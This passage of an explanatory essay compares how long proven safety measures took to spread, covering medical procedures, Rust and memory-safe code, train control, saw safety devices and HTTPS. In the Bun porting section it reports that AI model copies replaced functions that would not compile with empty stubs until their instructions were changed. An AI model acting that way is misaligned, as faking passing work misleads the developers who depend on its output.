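Balas and Boren chose nine medical procedures, most of them preventive. For each, they divided the share of patients receiving it by the number of years since a landmark trial, the study they treated as proof. The last column below applies their method to each procedure separately, dating each rate of use by the source they cite for it.

| Procedure | Landmark trial | Later rate of use | Years to reach 50% at that pace |
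|---|---|---|---|
| Flu vaccination | 1968 | 55% | 26 |
| Clot-dissolving drugs for heart attacks | 1971 | 20% | 45 |
| Pneumococcal vaccination | 1977 | 35.6% | 28 |
| Eye exams for diabetics | 1981 | 38.4% | 21 |
| Beta-blockers after a heart attack | 1982 | 61.9% | 12 |
| Mammography | 1982 | 70.4% | 11 |
| Cholesterol screening | 1984 | 65% | 8 |
| Test for hidden blood in the stool | 1986 | 17% | 18 |
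| Foot care for diabetics | 1993 | 20% | 13 |

Use of a procedure grew by an average of 3.2 percentage points a year, so one starting from zero would take 15.6 years to reach half of patients. A paper also waits about half a year for acceptance and another half year for print, which brings the total to roughly 17 years.

Balas and Boren split the 15.6 years into two stages. They allowed at least 6.3 years for a finding to reach reviews and textbooks, and the remaining 9.3 for doctors to act on it. Morris and colleagues object that the study behind the 6.3-year figure gave a range of 6 to 13 years, and that using the upper end would raise the total from 17 years to 23. The higher total seems mistaken, because Balas and Boren got the 9.3 years by subtraction, so a longer first stage would shorten the second and leave the total unchanged.

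The nine procedures are the weaker part of the calculation. Their times range from 8 to 45 years. Balas and Boren averaged the yearly increases in use, but averaging the times themselves gives 20 years. They also assumed that use grows in a straight line rather than an S-curve, and their usage figures for the stool test and foot care date from only five or six years after the trials. The result also depends on which trials are chosen as landmarks. The 1968 flu trial compared two kinds of vaccine, so it was probably not the first evidence that vaccination worked. The pneumococcal trial took place in the highlands of New Guinea, and American doctors could reasonably have wanted results from patients more like their own.

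Eight of the nine procedures prevent later harm or detect disease early, while the ninth, clot-dissolving drugs, treats an emergency under way. Most of the procedures also require the patient to attend and consent. The 17-year figure is therefore a better guide to the spread of preventive innovations than to the spread of medical research in general.

### The companion figure of 14 percent

People often quote the 17 years together with the claim that only 14 percent of research ever benefits patients. *Making research relevant* (Green, 2008) explains where the 14 percent comes from. Of every 100 completed studies, researchers never submit about 17, usually because they assume nobody will publish negative results. Journals reject 46 percent of the rest, which leaves 45. Poor indexing keeps database searches from finding 35 percent of the published papers, which leaves 29. Reviewers and textbook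 writers use half of those, so 14 or 15 remain.

Green, Ottoson and colleagues (2009) point out in *Diffusion Theory and Knowledge Dissemination, Utilization, and Integration in Public Health* that Balas and Boren assumed virtually no loss between the textbook and the patient. The 14 percent is therefore the share of studies that reach reviews and textbooks, and it does not measure how many patients get a treatment. *Latent Profile Analysis and Influencing Factors of Clinical Nurses’ Evidence‐Based Practice Implementation*, a 2026 nursing study, still gives the figure as the share of findings that reach clinical practice.

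The number is also less alarming than it sounds. Balas and Boren assembled the chain from unrelated studies, including one on the reproductive hazards of cocaine and one on how many liver disease trials a database search could find in the 1980s. Search has improved since then. Much research also should not change practice, because it is preliminary or badly designed. Green worries about the negative results, which could help a doctor see that a treatment does not suit some patients.

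### What later measurements found

Morris and colleagues compared two other estimates of 17 years, which probably agree with Balas and Boren's by coincidence. One team traced five advances in newborn care back through four generations of cited papers. It found lags of 13 years for artificial surfactant, which keeps premature babies' lungs open, 21 for intravenous feeding, and 17 for the other three. Another author gave 17 years as the upper limit for bringing a drug from discovery to market, with an average of 12. Morris and colleagues suggest that long lags are hard to trace because citation indexes and people's memories only go back so far, which would cap different estimates at similar lengths.

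*Translating Evidence from Research to Practice for Select Interventions in Cancer Control* (Khan, Neta and Chambers, 2022) measured the time from publication to 50 percent use for five practices: mammography, doctors' advice to quit smoking, colorectal cancer screening, testing for the virus that causes cervical cancer (HPV) alongside the usual smear, and HPV vaccination. *So what?*, a review of the field, gives the results as 13 years for advice to quit smoking, 21 for mammography and 15 on average. Balas and Boren's comparable figure, also measured from publication, was 15.6 years, so the average has hardly changed.

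Thomson and colleagues argue that a figure from 2000 is a poor guide to a world with smartphones, social media and a profession devoted to getting evidence into use. The HPV vaccine is evidence against this, since it arrived in this century and still took at least 13 years to reach half of the people it was meant for. But Khan and colleagues covered only five practices, and had to leave out many others because nobody had recorded their use or because the evidence kept changing. In one of the five, use passed 50 percent four years before the first guideline appeared. For mammography, Balas and Boren's method gives 11 years, while Khan and colleagues found 21, presumably because the two studies started from different trials.

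### Two drugs for heart attacks

Estimates of how long experts took to recommend clot-dissolving drugs for heart attacks depend on when the evidence is considered sufficient. Most heart attacks begin when a clot blocks an artery that feeds the heart, and a drug such as streptokinase can dissolve it. A European group published a controlled trial of streptokinase in 1971. According to Balas and Boren, experts took 13 years to recommend these drugs after trials showed they worked. Morris and colleagues, citing the same study, put the delay at six years, counting from a review of the evidence. In 1989, when the US drug regulator approved another clot-dissolving drug, about 20 percent of patients were receiving a drug of this kind.

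If the 1971 trial was sufficient evidence, use of the drugs had grown by about one percentage point a year, and at that pace half of patients would have received them by 2016. If evidence is sufficient only once it persuades experts, and the 13 years are counted from 1971, the starting date is about 1984. Use then grew by four points a year and would have reached half of patients in about 1997. Both estimates use the same record of what doctors did and differ only in the starting date. Half may also be the wrong target, because these drugs can cause dangerous bleeding and work best in the first hours, so many patients should not get them.

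The starting date is clearer for beta-blockers, which slow the heart and reduce its workload. An American randomized trial published in 1982 tested one of them, propranolol, in heart attack patients. In 1997, 61.9 percent of eligible patients in reporting health plans received a beta-blocker. If use grew steadily from zero in 1982, it passed half in about 1994, twelve years after the trial. Beta-blockers were familiar tablets, whereas streptokinase could cause bleeding within hours, which probably explains some of the difference in adoption time.

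### Six surgical trials in England

Schmidtke, Evison and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical implementation gap*, used English hospital records from 2001 to 2020 to track what happened after the results of six publicly funded trials gave surgeons a reason to change their practice. They then interviewed 25 people, including trial authors and surgeons.

| Condition | What the trial favored | What English hospitals did |
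|---|---|---|
| Stroke | Feeding through the nose, not through the abdominal wall | Changed, about ten years later |
| Bulge in the main abdominal artery | Repair from inside the artery, on deaths within 30 days | Followed the evidence as it developed |
| Knee replacement | Resurfacing the kneecap, on cost-effectiveness | Began to change before the results |
| Varicose veins (two trials) | Surgery over conservative treatment; later, laser treatment over surgery | Did not follow; a further trial superseded the results |
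| Acid reflux | Surgery over drugs | Did not follow; surgical referrals fell as drug treatment grew |

Schmidtke and colleagues conclude that systematic failure to respond to evidence is no longer apparent, at least in planned surgery in a rich country. But practice followed three of the six trials they examined, about the same proportion as in older studies. In the knee case, practice changed before the trial, so the trial can't have caused the change. Their new explanation is that surgeons seemed to weigh each trial against everything else they knew, and often had a plausible reason for not following it. Some of these reasons came from people explaining their own decisions, but anyone can check that a later trial superseded the varicose vein results.

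### Implementation science

Implementation science is the study of how to get proven practices into regular use. *Dissemination and Implementation Science for Public Health Professionals* dates the name to the 1990s and traces some of the ideas to the 1940s. Diffusion researchers had mostly observed how innovations spread, while implementation researchers try to get them adopted and measure whether they succeeded. In 2004 Trisha Greenhalgh and colleagues published a systematic review of how innovations spread through service organizations, and the field has since produced dozens of frameworks.

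The Consolidated Framework for Implementation Research, published in 2009 and revised in 2022, is one of the most widely used implementation frameworks. The original version sorts 41 factors into five domains: the innovation itself (how strong the evidence is, what it costs), the individuals involved (their knowledge and confidence), the inner setting (the organization's culture and resources), the outer setting (outside policies, incentives and patients' needs) and the process of encouraging uptake. Geneva's bedside alcohol rub changed the inner setting, and Ontario's rule that hospitals report their checklist use was part of the outer setting. The Commonwealth Fund's *Blueprint for the Dissemination of Evidence-Based Practices in Health Care* (2010) uses a simpler framework that keeps Rogers's five attributes and adds the adopting organization and its environment, including economic incentives.

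These frameworks are useful as checklists before a program starts but much less useful for prediction. Schmidtke and colleagues coded their interviews against all 41 factors and found one consistent pattern. People cited other evidence when they had not followed a trial or had followed it late. With 41 factors and six trials, a researcher can find an explanation for almost any outcome.

Trials of particular strategies are more informative. Balas and Boren describe a pooled analysis of 33 studies, with 1,547 clinicians and 54,693 patients, that tested reminding doctors when a patient was due for a vaccine or a test. These prompts raised the delivery of preventive care by 13.1 percent, apparently in percentage points, with gains ranging from 5.8 for smear tests to 18.3 for flu vaccination. Running the prompts for longer didn't increase the effect. Prompting therefore gives a one-time gain equal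 to about four years of ordinary spread, at the 3.2 points a year that Balas and Boren measured.

Giving doctors research evidence alongside data on their own patients can also change practice. In a randomized trial at five dialysis centers, doctors who received both started 15.3 percent of patients on peritoneal dialysis, which patients can do at home, compared with 2.4 percent in the control group. The difference was barely statistically significant. Education without such support has a poorer record, as with the one-off teaching sessions in the hand hygiene studies.

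Green thinks this approach starts too late. He argues that most efforts treat doctors as passive recipients of research findings, when doctors already have experience, too little time and patients unlike those in the trial. In an example from Balas and Boren, only 4 to 13 percent of patients who had coronary bypass surgery would have qualified for the trials that established its value. Green wants more research done in ordinary practices, though he accepts strict filtering for drugs and other biomedical treatments, because a poorly tested one could do great harm.

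### Adopting too late and adopting too early

Longer delays reduce the return on medical research. One estimate cited by Morris and colleagues puts the health return on British cardiovascular research at 9 percent a year if results take 17 years to reach patients, 13 percent if they take 10 years, and 6 percent if they take 25.

That calculation assumes that the treatments work. While experts hesitated over clot-dissolving drugs, doctors widely gave heart attack patients lidocaine to prevent dangerous heart rhythms, and did so for 25 years without evidence that it was effective. Lidocaine can make abnormal beats disappear from a monitor, which may be why doctors trusted it. Critics of hasty adoption, such as the physician Vinay Prasad, use the term "medical reversal" for cases where a better study shows that an established treatment is no better than what it replaced, or is worse.

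People adopted both proven and unproven medicines quickly during the Covid-19 pandemic. *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* discussed in June 2020 how a vaccine could take 17 months instead of 17 years, and regulators authorized the first ones that December, after large randomized trials. People also took ivermectin, a drug for parasites, which Thomson and colleagues cite as a warning about using unproven cures. They think fast adoption suits low-risk measures with strong evidence, and that a "strategic delay" sometimes leaves time for useful changes.

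A simple model makes the trade-off explicit. Suppose that a treatment has a probability *w* of working, that it does *b* of good a year if it works and *h* of harm a year if it doesn't, and that a decisive trial will report in *T* years. Suppose also that doctors need *R* further years to give up a treatment that the trial has discredited. Adopting now is better than waiting when

*w* × *b* × *T* > (1 − *w*) × *h* × (*T* + *R*)

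With a trial due in three years, the required probability is:

| Yearly harm if it fails, compared with yearly benefit if it works | Years to abandon it | Adopt now if the chance that it works exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0 | 50% |
| Equal | 10 | 81% |
| One tenth | 10 | 30% |

The time needed to abandon a treatment matters as much as its possible harm, but people who measure adoption lags rarely count it. The model also holds only if somebody runs the trial. Early adoption makes a trial harder to run, as it did for the surgical checklist, and doctors may be unwilling to withhold a treatment they already use. A mistake may therefore never be discovered.

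## Memory-safe programming languages

Programmers have known for decades that some languages prevent memory-safety bugs, which are errors in how a program uses memory. Java and Python prevent nearly all of them. But programmers kept writing operating systems and browsers in C and C++, which prevent almost none, because the safe languages were slower and gave them less control. Rust, the first widely used memory-safe language to avoid most of these drawbacks, reached version 1.0 in 2015. Ten years later, it made up about half of the new low-level code Google was writing for Android, its phone operating system.

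### How the bugs arise and how languages prevent them

A C program has to reserve memory before it stores data there, and release the memory afterwards. This program gets the order wrong:

```
char *name = malloc(16);    // reserve 16 bytes
strcpy(name, "Ada");        // store a user's name there
free(name);                 // release the 16 bytes
char *pass = malloc(16);    // reserve 16 bytes again
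strcpy(pass, "secret");     // store a password there
printf("%s", name);         // print the name
```

After the third line, `name` still holds the address of memory the program has released. The second request for memory often returns the same 16 bytes, so the last line may print the password. Programmers call this a use-after-free. The other classic error is the buffer overflow, in which a program writes, say, 20 characters into 16 bytes and overwrites the memory that follows. An attacker who controls the misplaced data can sometimes make the computer run the attacker's own code.

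These bugs are hard to spot when the release of memory and its later use are far apart. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, lists several from Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs. In one, a program could reset a data-compression stream while a write to it was still running in the background, and the write would then use memory that Bun had already released.

Most memory-safe languages use garbage collection. While the program runs, the language's software periodically works out which data the program can still reach and frees only the memory used by the rest. The error in the example above could not happen, because the name would stay in memory as long as any code could still use it.

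Rust instead checks ownership when the compiler turns the source code into something a computer can run. Each piece of data has one owner, and the program releases the memory when the owner goes out of use. Other code may borrow the data, but the compiler rejects the program if a borrowed reference could outlast the owner. A Rust version of the example would not compile. Rust catches most overflows while the program runs, by stopping the program before it writes past the end of the buffer.

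Memory-safety bugs cause most serious vulnerabilities in large C and C++ programs. Chromium's *Memory safety* reports that about 70 percent of 912 serious security bugs found since 2015 in Chromium, the code behind Google's Chrome browser, were memory-safety bugs, and that half of those were use-after-free bugs. Microsoft (2019) gives the same share for the vulnerabilities it catalogued each year. That share had hardly changed in over a decade, and Microsoft concluded that tools and training were not preventing these bugs. The tools may still have reduced them, since the share would stay constant if other kinds of bug became rarer at the same rate, but they clearly had not solved the problem.

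### The wait for a competitive language

The Lisp language had garbage collection by about 1960, and Java made it mainstream after 1995. It spread quickly in business software and websites, where a short pause rarely matters, but it can slow programs that have limited memory. In an experiment that Matthew Hertz and Emery Berger published in 2005, Java programs ran as fast with garbage collection as with manual memory management only when they had about five times as much memory. With three times as much, they ran 17 percent slower. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) explains that Java and its relative Kotlin can't replace C++ in an operating system, which needs low-level control and predictable timing.

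Systems programmers first got a memory-safe language they would accept in 2015, about 55 years after Lisp. The delay was mostly in invention, since they had few suitable languages to adopt before then. Airlines were in a similar position before TCAS, and in both cases the invention might have come sooner if more people had pushed for it. In the early 2000s researchers at AT&T and Cornell built Cyclone, a safe variant of C that used some of the compile-time ideas Rust later adopted, but it never attracted many users. Rust began as one programmer's side project in 2006. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and has to issue emergency fixes for memory-safety bugs, began sponsoring it in 2009.

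The lag after Rust 1.0, released in 2015, has been much shorter, at least for Google. Android began moving new development to memory-safe languages in about 2019, supported Rust from Android 12 in 2021, and was adding as much new Rust as new C++ in 2025. Regular use therefore began six years after a competitive language became available, and Rust took ten years to reach half of Android's new low-level code. Google had unusually strong reasons to switch and plenty of engineers, so the industry as a whole will probably take longer.

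### Android's switch

According to Dark Reading's *Memory-Safe Code Adoption Has Made Android Safer*, Google aimed for a gradual transition, and Android 13 in 2022 was the first version in which most new code was in a memory-safe language. Google did not try to convert Android's existing C and C++. Much of the new memory-safe code was Java and Kotlin. Rust made up about 21 percent of the new native code, the low-level code that would otherwise be C or C++ (Google, 2022). Android then contained about 1.5 million lines of Rust, in components such as the store for encryption keys, and nobody had found a memory-safety vulnerability in that code. By late 2025, Android contained about 5 million lines of Rust.

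Memory-safety bugs caused 76 percent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019, 24 percent in 2024 and less than 20 percent in 2025, the latest figure. The number of memory-safety vulnerabilities also fell, apart from a slight rise in 2023, so the share did not fall only because other bugs multiplied. Google (2024) projected 36 memory-safety vulnerabilities for 2024. Rust can't have caused the first part of the fall, because Android did not support it until 2021. Google also credits its parallel work on making existing C and C++ code safer, and has no comparison group that would separate the effect of that work from the effect of Rust.

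Vander Stoep counts one potential memory-safety vulnerability in the 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++. One vulnerability is too few for a precise rate, and recent code contains bugs that nobody has found yet. But these doubts don't matter much, because even if the true count for Rust were ten times higher, its rate would still be 500 times lower.

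Google's engineers also came to find Rust quicker to work with. They withdrew medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes of those sizes. Rust changes also spent about 25 percent less time in review and needed about 20 percent fewer revisions. Vander Stoep compared changes of similar size by overlapping groups of programmers, but the changes were not randomly assigned to a language, and writing a new component in Rust may be easier than altering an old one in C++. If the gains are real, *c* in the adopter's inequality is negative for new code, and a firm would switch even if it bore none of the harm from a security breach.

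### Why old code matters less than new code

Android became safer much faster than the turnover formula for cars predicts. By that formula, switching only new code to a memory-safe language should take decades to make a large program safe, because the old code stays in use. Google's explanation is that vulnerabilities decay. People find and fix the bugs in a piece of code as it ages, so most of the remaining ones are in new or recently changed code. If the average vulnerability survives λ years, the density of vulnerabilities in code of age *t* is e^(−*t*/λ) times the density in new code.

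In Android and Chromium, the average lifetime of a vulnerability (λ) is about 2.5 years. Half the vulnerabilities are therefore gone after about 21 months, and vulnerability density is 7.4 times lower in five-year-old code than in new code. A 2022 study of open-source software by Alexopoulos and colleagues, which Google cites, implies a slower decay, with density 3.4 times lower after five years.

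Suppose a company has added a million lines of C++ a year for 20 years, that each million lines brings 100 memory-safety vulnerabilities, and that the average vulnerability goes undiscovered for 2.5 years. The program then holds about 100 × 2.5 = 250 undiscovered vulnerabilities at any time. The company then starts writing new code in Rust, which we assume for simplicity adds none, and leaves the 20 million old lines unchanged.

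| Years after the switch begins | Rust's share of all code, if all new code switches at once | Vulnerabilities left, if all new code switches at once | Vulnerabilities left, if new code switches evenly over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 250 | 250 |
| 1 | 5% | 168 | 246 |
| 2 | 9% | 112 | 234 |
| 5 | 20% | 34 | 179 |
| 10 | 33% | 5 | 61 |

After five years of writing only Rust, 80 percent of the program is still C++, but 86 percent of the vulnerabilities are gone. If the company had instead rewritten the oldest 10 million lines in Rust and kept writing new code in C++, it would have removed fewer than 5 of the initial 250 vulnerabilities and done ten times as much work as writing one year's new code. The last column is closer to what a real company can do, since programmers need time to learn Rust. Google's simulation also assumes a ten-year transition, in a program that doubles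 in size every six years.

The argument depends on people continuing to look for bugs in the old code and on the fixes reaching users. It is also based on how quickly people find bugs with current methods. If a new method made old code much easier to search, people would find many more old vulnerabilities, and attackers could find them too.

### Linux, Windows and government pressure

Linux, the system at the core of Android and most servers, accepted its first Rust support in December 2022. Some maintainers of its C code objected that a second language would make the system harder to maintain, and one leader of the Rust effort resigned in 2024 over the disputes. At the end of 2025 the maintainers agreed that Rust was no longer an experiment. Android first switched on Rust support in its own version of Linux 6.12, which also included Android's first Rust driver for everyday use. Microsoft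 was rewriting parts of the core Windows code in Rust by April 2023, according to a news report cited in *Beyond Source Code* (2026).

Governments began promoting memory-safe languages after the leading companies had started adopting them. The US National Security Agency recommended them in November 2022, and Malwarebytes' *Android is slowly mastering memory management vulnerabilities* (2022) notes that Google published its Android figures soon afterwards. In December 2023 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, joined the NSA in urging software makers to publish plans for moving away from unsafe languages. A White House report made the same case to the industry in February 2024, and later that year DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced a program to translate C into Rust automatically.

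None of this obliges a private company to change languages. Software licenses usually disclaim liability, so a software maker bears little of the harm when attackers exploit its bugs, and advice does not change that. Google instead attributes its own decision to the rising cost of dealing with the vulnerabilities.

### Objections to switching

The main alternative to memory-safe languages is hardening C++. Google (2021) considered making C++ safe at compile time for Chrome, but found that the language's design doesn't allow this. It could either make C++ safer but slower or use another language, and it tried both. One of its tools, MiraclePtr, prevents use-after-free bugs by holding back released memory that some code might still refer to. This uses more memory, which is scarce on phones. Hardening has a clear advantage in that it can protect old code without a rewrite, and it can also protect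 Rust code. Android's one potential Rust vulnerability was a buffer overflow in an image decoder. Engineers caught it before release, and a hardened memory allocator had already made it impossible to exploit.

That overflow was possible because Rust lets programmers mark a block of code as `unsafe` and do things there that the compiler can't check, such as accessing hardware directly. About 4 percent of Android's Rust, or 200,000 lines, is in such blocks. Critics have argued that this code could be at least as buggy as C. If it were as buggy as Android's C and C++, it would contain about 200 vulnerabilities, but Google has found one. Vander Stoep suggests this is because programmers review unsafe blocks more closely and most of Rust's checks still apply inside them.

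Interoperability is a harder problem. New Rust code has to work with old C and C++, and the Rust compiler can't check what that older code does. In 2026, Bun's programmers ran into a bug in which Rust code passed memory to a C library and then automatically freed it before the library had finished using it. The compiler gave no warning. Google has funded work on interoperability, including a $1 million grant to the Rust Foundation, and considers making it safe and convenient a better investment than rewriting everything.

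Retraining costs are harder to estimate. Review times for Rust code fell markedly between 2023 and 2024, which Vander Stoep tentatively attributes to the team's growing experience. The first years of a switch therefore probably cost more than the later figures suggest, and a company with few Rust programmers may give up before it sees the benefits.

### Porting Bun with AI

Rewriting a large program used to be too expensive for most companies. *AdaTrans* (2026) reports that c2rust, an older tool for translating C into Rust, puts about 98 percent of its output in unsafe blocks, so the translated code is barely safer than the original. An AI model given the same task without special help used unsafe blocks in only about 1 percent of files.

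The largest public test is Bun, which Jarred Sumner had written in Zig, a language that, like C, leaves memory management to the programmer. In May 2026 he used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to translate all 535,496 lines into Rust. Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025, so Sumner's account of the translation describes his employer's product.

Sumner first had the AI write a guide to converting Zig patterns into Rust, and a table of how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. About 64 copies of the model then worked in parallel. For each file, one copy wrote the translation, two checked it for faults without seeing the first copy's reasoning, and another applied the corrections. The first drafts produced about 16,000 compiler errors, which the models fixed by the same method. At one point the models replaced functions that would not compile with empty ones,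 and Sumner had to change their instructions.

The work took 11 days and would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, or 31 cents a line. Sumner estimates that it would have taken three engineers a year. At $300,000 each, they would have cost more than five times as much, and Bun would have had no fixes or new features in the meantime. He says the team would never have done it by hand and would have kept fixing the bugs one by one.

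Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million checks, passed on all six platforms before Sumner merged the new code on May 14. The tests were written in TypeScript rather than Zig, so they worked unchanged on the Rust version. He later counted 19 new faults that the tests had missed, mostly where the same line of code means different things in Zig and Rust. In one, the translation put a necessary step inside a check that Rust leaves out of release builds.

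Outsiders have confirmed some of Sumner's account. He said that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had used the Rust version since June, and Willison (2026), an independent programmer, found the names of 563 Rust source files in his installed copy. Prisma, which runs customers' applications on Bun, had problems with memory leaks and connection failures in the old version. These were gone when it tested the new version, and it put that version into service. No outsider seems to have checked the cost, the estimate of a year's work, or the reported speed gains of 2 to 5 percent.

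The safety of the new code is less certain. Two days after the merge, *Bun Rust Rewrite* (abhay-byte, 2026) described a public bug report showing that code outside any unsafe block could refer to released memory, which Rust is meant to prevent. Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026), itself AI-generated, counted 13,365 unsafe blocks a week after the merge. It estimated that about 9,300 could be removed and found that some functions marked safe were not. In July about 13,000 remained, covering about 4 percent of the code. Many will stay because Bun relies on large C and C++ libraries.

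The stable release came on August 20 and also contained much other work, according to its announcement, *Bun 1.4* (2026). That was 14 weeks after the merge, so checking and repairing the translation took far longer than producing it. *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings* (2026) gives a reason to expect the same in other projects. Its AI agents audited Rust code that connects to C and C++, and different audits of the same code found different bugs, so one clean audit is weak evidence that code is safe.

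Bun was also a favorable case for AI translation. It was five years old, changed constantly, kept producing memory bugs and had a huge test suite written in a separate language. A thirty-year-old C library may have few tests and few memory-safety bugs left to remove. Translating it would replace all of its code with new code, which would bring mistakes of other kinds, like the 19 in Bun's translation. On the decay argument, AI translation is most useful for code that is young, exposed to attackers and well tested, and for old code that programmers still change often.

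## What predicted fast adoption across the cases

Most of the safety measures described so far eventually spread, so comparing only those would make adoption look easier than it is. In the United States, railroads took 50 years to install a system that stops trains before they collide, and most new table saws still lack a device from 1999 that stops the blade when it touches skin. Encryption of ordinary web pages, by contrast, spread within about five years once it became free.

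### Positive train control

Positive train control tracks trains by satellite and radio, and slows or stops a train that passes a red signal or goes too fast. The campaign for it began after two passenger trains collided near Darien, Connecticut, in 1969, killing four people, according to the NTSB's *Testimony on Amtrak* (2019). The NTSB asked the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), the US rail regulator, to consider automatic control on lines where passenger trains have to pass each other. At the time, much of the rail industry was close to financial collapse.

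The date when positive train control was proven to work is debatable. The Congressional Research Service's *Positive Train Control (PTC)* (2018) traces simpler devices, which brake a train if the engineer ignores a signal, to the early 1900s. Federal rules have required such equipment since 1947 for passenger trains running faster than 79 miles an hour. But a system covering the whole network also needs data on each train's weight, the slope of the track and the position of the switches, and railroads began pilot programs for such systems only in the 1990s.

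The Los Angeles Times' *The U.S. finally has a system to prevent deadly rail accidents* (2021) describes a mid-1990s FRA study that estimated automatic control would prevent about seven deaths a year. That was too few to justify the cost, so the agency concluded that it could not order railroads to adopt it. On September 12, 2008, a commuter train engineer who was texting ran a red signal at Chatsworth, in Los Angeles, and hit a freight train. Twenty-five people died, and within weeks Congress required automatic control by the end of 2015.

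Metrolink, the commuter railroad in the Chatsworth collision, was the first to finish, in 2015. Others lobbied for more time, and Congress moved the deadline to 2018, with extensions to 2020. According to the FRA's *Federal Railroad Administration Announces Landmark Achievement* (2020), 41 railroads had the system running on all 57,536 required miles two days before the final deadline.

The long delay was not clearly a mistake. The system cost about $14 billion by the industry's estimate. Saving seven lives a year, valued at $10 million each, would be worth $1.4 billion over 20 years, a tenth of that cost. The magazine Trains reports that the 154 preventable accidents the NTSB investigated also injured 6,883 people, or about 138 a year. Preventing each injury would have to be worth more than $4 million for the total benefit to match the cost. Trains considers the NTSB's figures a significant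 understatement, but the true figures would have to be several times higher to change the result.

Railroads might have recovered much of the cost in other ways. The FRA's *An Examination of the Costs and Business Benefits* (1997) found that the benefits it could quantify covered 40 to 90 percent of the cost, depending on the route. But by 2018 no American railroad was installing the fuller version, which would also save fuel and let more trains run on a line. The Congressional Research Service attributes this to the extra cost and the deadline, so the law may have pushed railroads toward the version that benefited them least.

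### Table saws

A flesh-detecting saw runs a weak electrical signal through its blade. When skin touches the blade, the signal changes and a spring drives a metal block into the teeth, stopping the blade within a few thousandths of a second. This ruins the block and usually the blade. Woodworking Network's *CPSC drops plan to require table saw safety devices* dates the invention to 1999. The large saw makers declined to license it, so the inventor, Stephen Gass, founded SawStop, which began selling its own, more expensive saws in 2004.

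The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the federal regulator of household products, began work on a table saw safety rule in October 2011 and proposed one in May 2017. It withdrew the proposal on September 29, 2025, according to the Federal Register. CPSC argued that the rule would have created a monopoly by requiring one patented technology. The objection has some merit, although SawStop had promised in 2024 to give up a key patent if the rule took effect. Consumer advocates quoted in ConsumerAffairs' *CPSC drops key safety rules on table saws* predicted more amputations.

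The regulator estimates that table saw blades send about 30,000 Americans to emergency rooms each year. That is more people than the 154 rail accidents killed or injured over 50 years. But saws injure people one at a time, so no single disaster pushed Congress to act.

### Encrypted web pages

HTTPS encrypts the traffic between a browser and a website so that nobody on the network between them can read or alter it. Netscape, an early browser maker, introduced it in the mid-1990s, and banks and shops soon used it, but most other sites did not. To use HTTPS, a site needs a certificate, a file in which a trusted organization confirms who controls the site's address. Owners usually had to pay for a certificate every year and install it by hand.

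In December 2015 Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit service, began offering the public free certificates that software could request, install and renew automatically. According to Mozilla, the share of pages opened in Firefox that were encrypted rose from about 40 percent at the end of 2015 to about 80 percent in early 2020.

Free certificates were only one cause of the increase. The share was already rising, partly because large sites had switched after the 2013 disclosures about government surveillance. Google began ranking encrypted sites slightly higher in 2014, and its browser began labeling unencrypted pages "Not secure" in 2018. But free certificates removed the main cost for small sites, which had the least reason to pay it.

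### Thirteen cases side by side

The dates below show when each measure was proven, when it came into regular use, and when its use became nearly universal. Several are disputed, usually because people disagree about what counts as proof.

| Case | Proof | First regular use | Near-universal use | Dates from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ether | 1846 | 1846–47 | About 1853, disputed | Gawande |
| Antiseptic surgery | 1867, disputed | 1867 | No agreed date | Gawande; Worboys |
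| Lemon juice for scurvy | 1601 or 1747, disputed | 1795 | 1865 | Rogers |
| Seat belts | 1955 | 1964, as standard equipment | 91% worn in 2025 | Ronan; NHTSA |
| Ground proximity warnings | Early 1970s | Early 1970s | Due December 1975, with extensions | FAA |
| Collision warnings (TCAS) | 1980s, disputed | About 1990 | 1993 | FAA |
| Crew resource management | Disputed | 1979–81 | 1998, large US airlines | Helmreich and colleagues; FAA |
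| Hand hygiene | 1847 | 1847 | Not reached; about 50% | Stang and colleagues; Gibas and colleagues |
| Surgical checklist | 2009, disputed | 2008–09 | 2010 in Ontario, on paper | Haynes and colleagues; Urbach and colleagues |
| Rust in Android | 2015 | 2021 | Not reached; half of new low-level code | Vander Stoep |
| Positive train control | 1900s to 1990s, disputed | 2015 | 2020 | Los Angeles Times; FRA |
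| Flesh-detecting saws | 1999 | 2004 | Not reached | Woodworking Network; SawStop |
| HTTPS | Mid-1990s | Mid-1990s | About 2020 | Mozilla |

The next table covers the conditions of adoption. A competitive version is one that adopters could use without giving up much that they valued.

| Case | Who paid | Who was protected | Results visible to the adopter | Competitive version | Trigger | Mandate | Action |
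|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ether | Surgeon | Patient | In minutes | From the start | Demonstration | None | Each operation |
| Antiseptic surgery | Surgeon | Patient | No | Later, as asepsis | None | None | Each operation |
| Lemon juice | Navy | Sailors | In days | Yes | None | Navy order, 1795 | Daily |
| Seat belts | Car buyer | Wearer | No | From 1959 | Airbag order, 1984 | Fitting 1968, wearing from 1984 | Every trip |
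| Ground proximity warnings | Airline | Crew, passengers | Rarely | Yes | Crashes | 1974 | Once |
| TCAS | Airline | Crew, passengers, people below | Rarely | From the mid-1980s | Collision, 1986 | 1987 | Once |
| Crew resource management | Airline | Crew, passengers | Partly | Yes | Crash, 1978 | 1995 | Every flight |
| Hand hygiene | Staff | Mainly patients | No | From the 1990s, as alcohol rub | Campaigns | Hospital rules | Many times a day |
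| Surgical checklist | Surgical team | Patient | No | Yes | Study, 2009 | Ontario reporting rule, 2010 | Each operation |
| Rust in Android | Google | Phone users | In bug counts | From 2015 | Cost of bugs | None | Once per piece of code |
| Positive train control | Railroads, with public money | Crew, passengers | No | No | Collision, 2008 | 2008 | Once |
| Flesh-detecting saws | Saw buyer | Saw user | In a demonstration | No | None | Withdrawn 2025 | Once |
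| HTTPS | Site owner | Visitors | Only through browser labels | From 2015 | Free certificates | None | Once, then automatic |

### Testing the predictors

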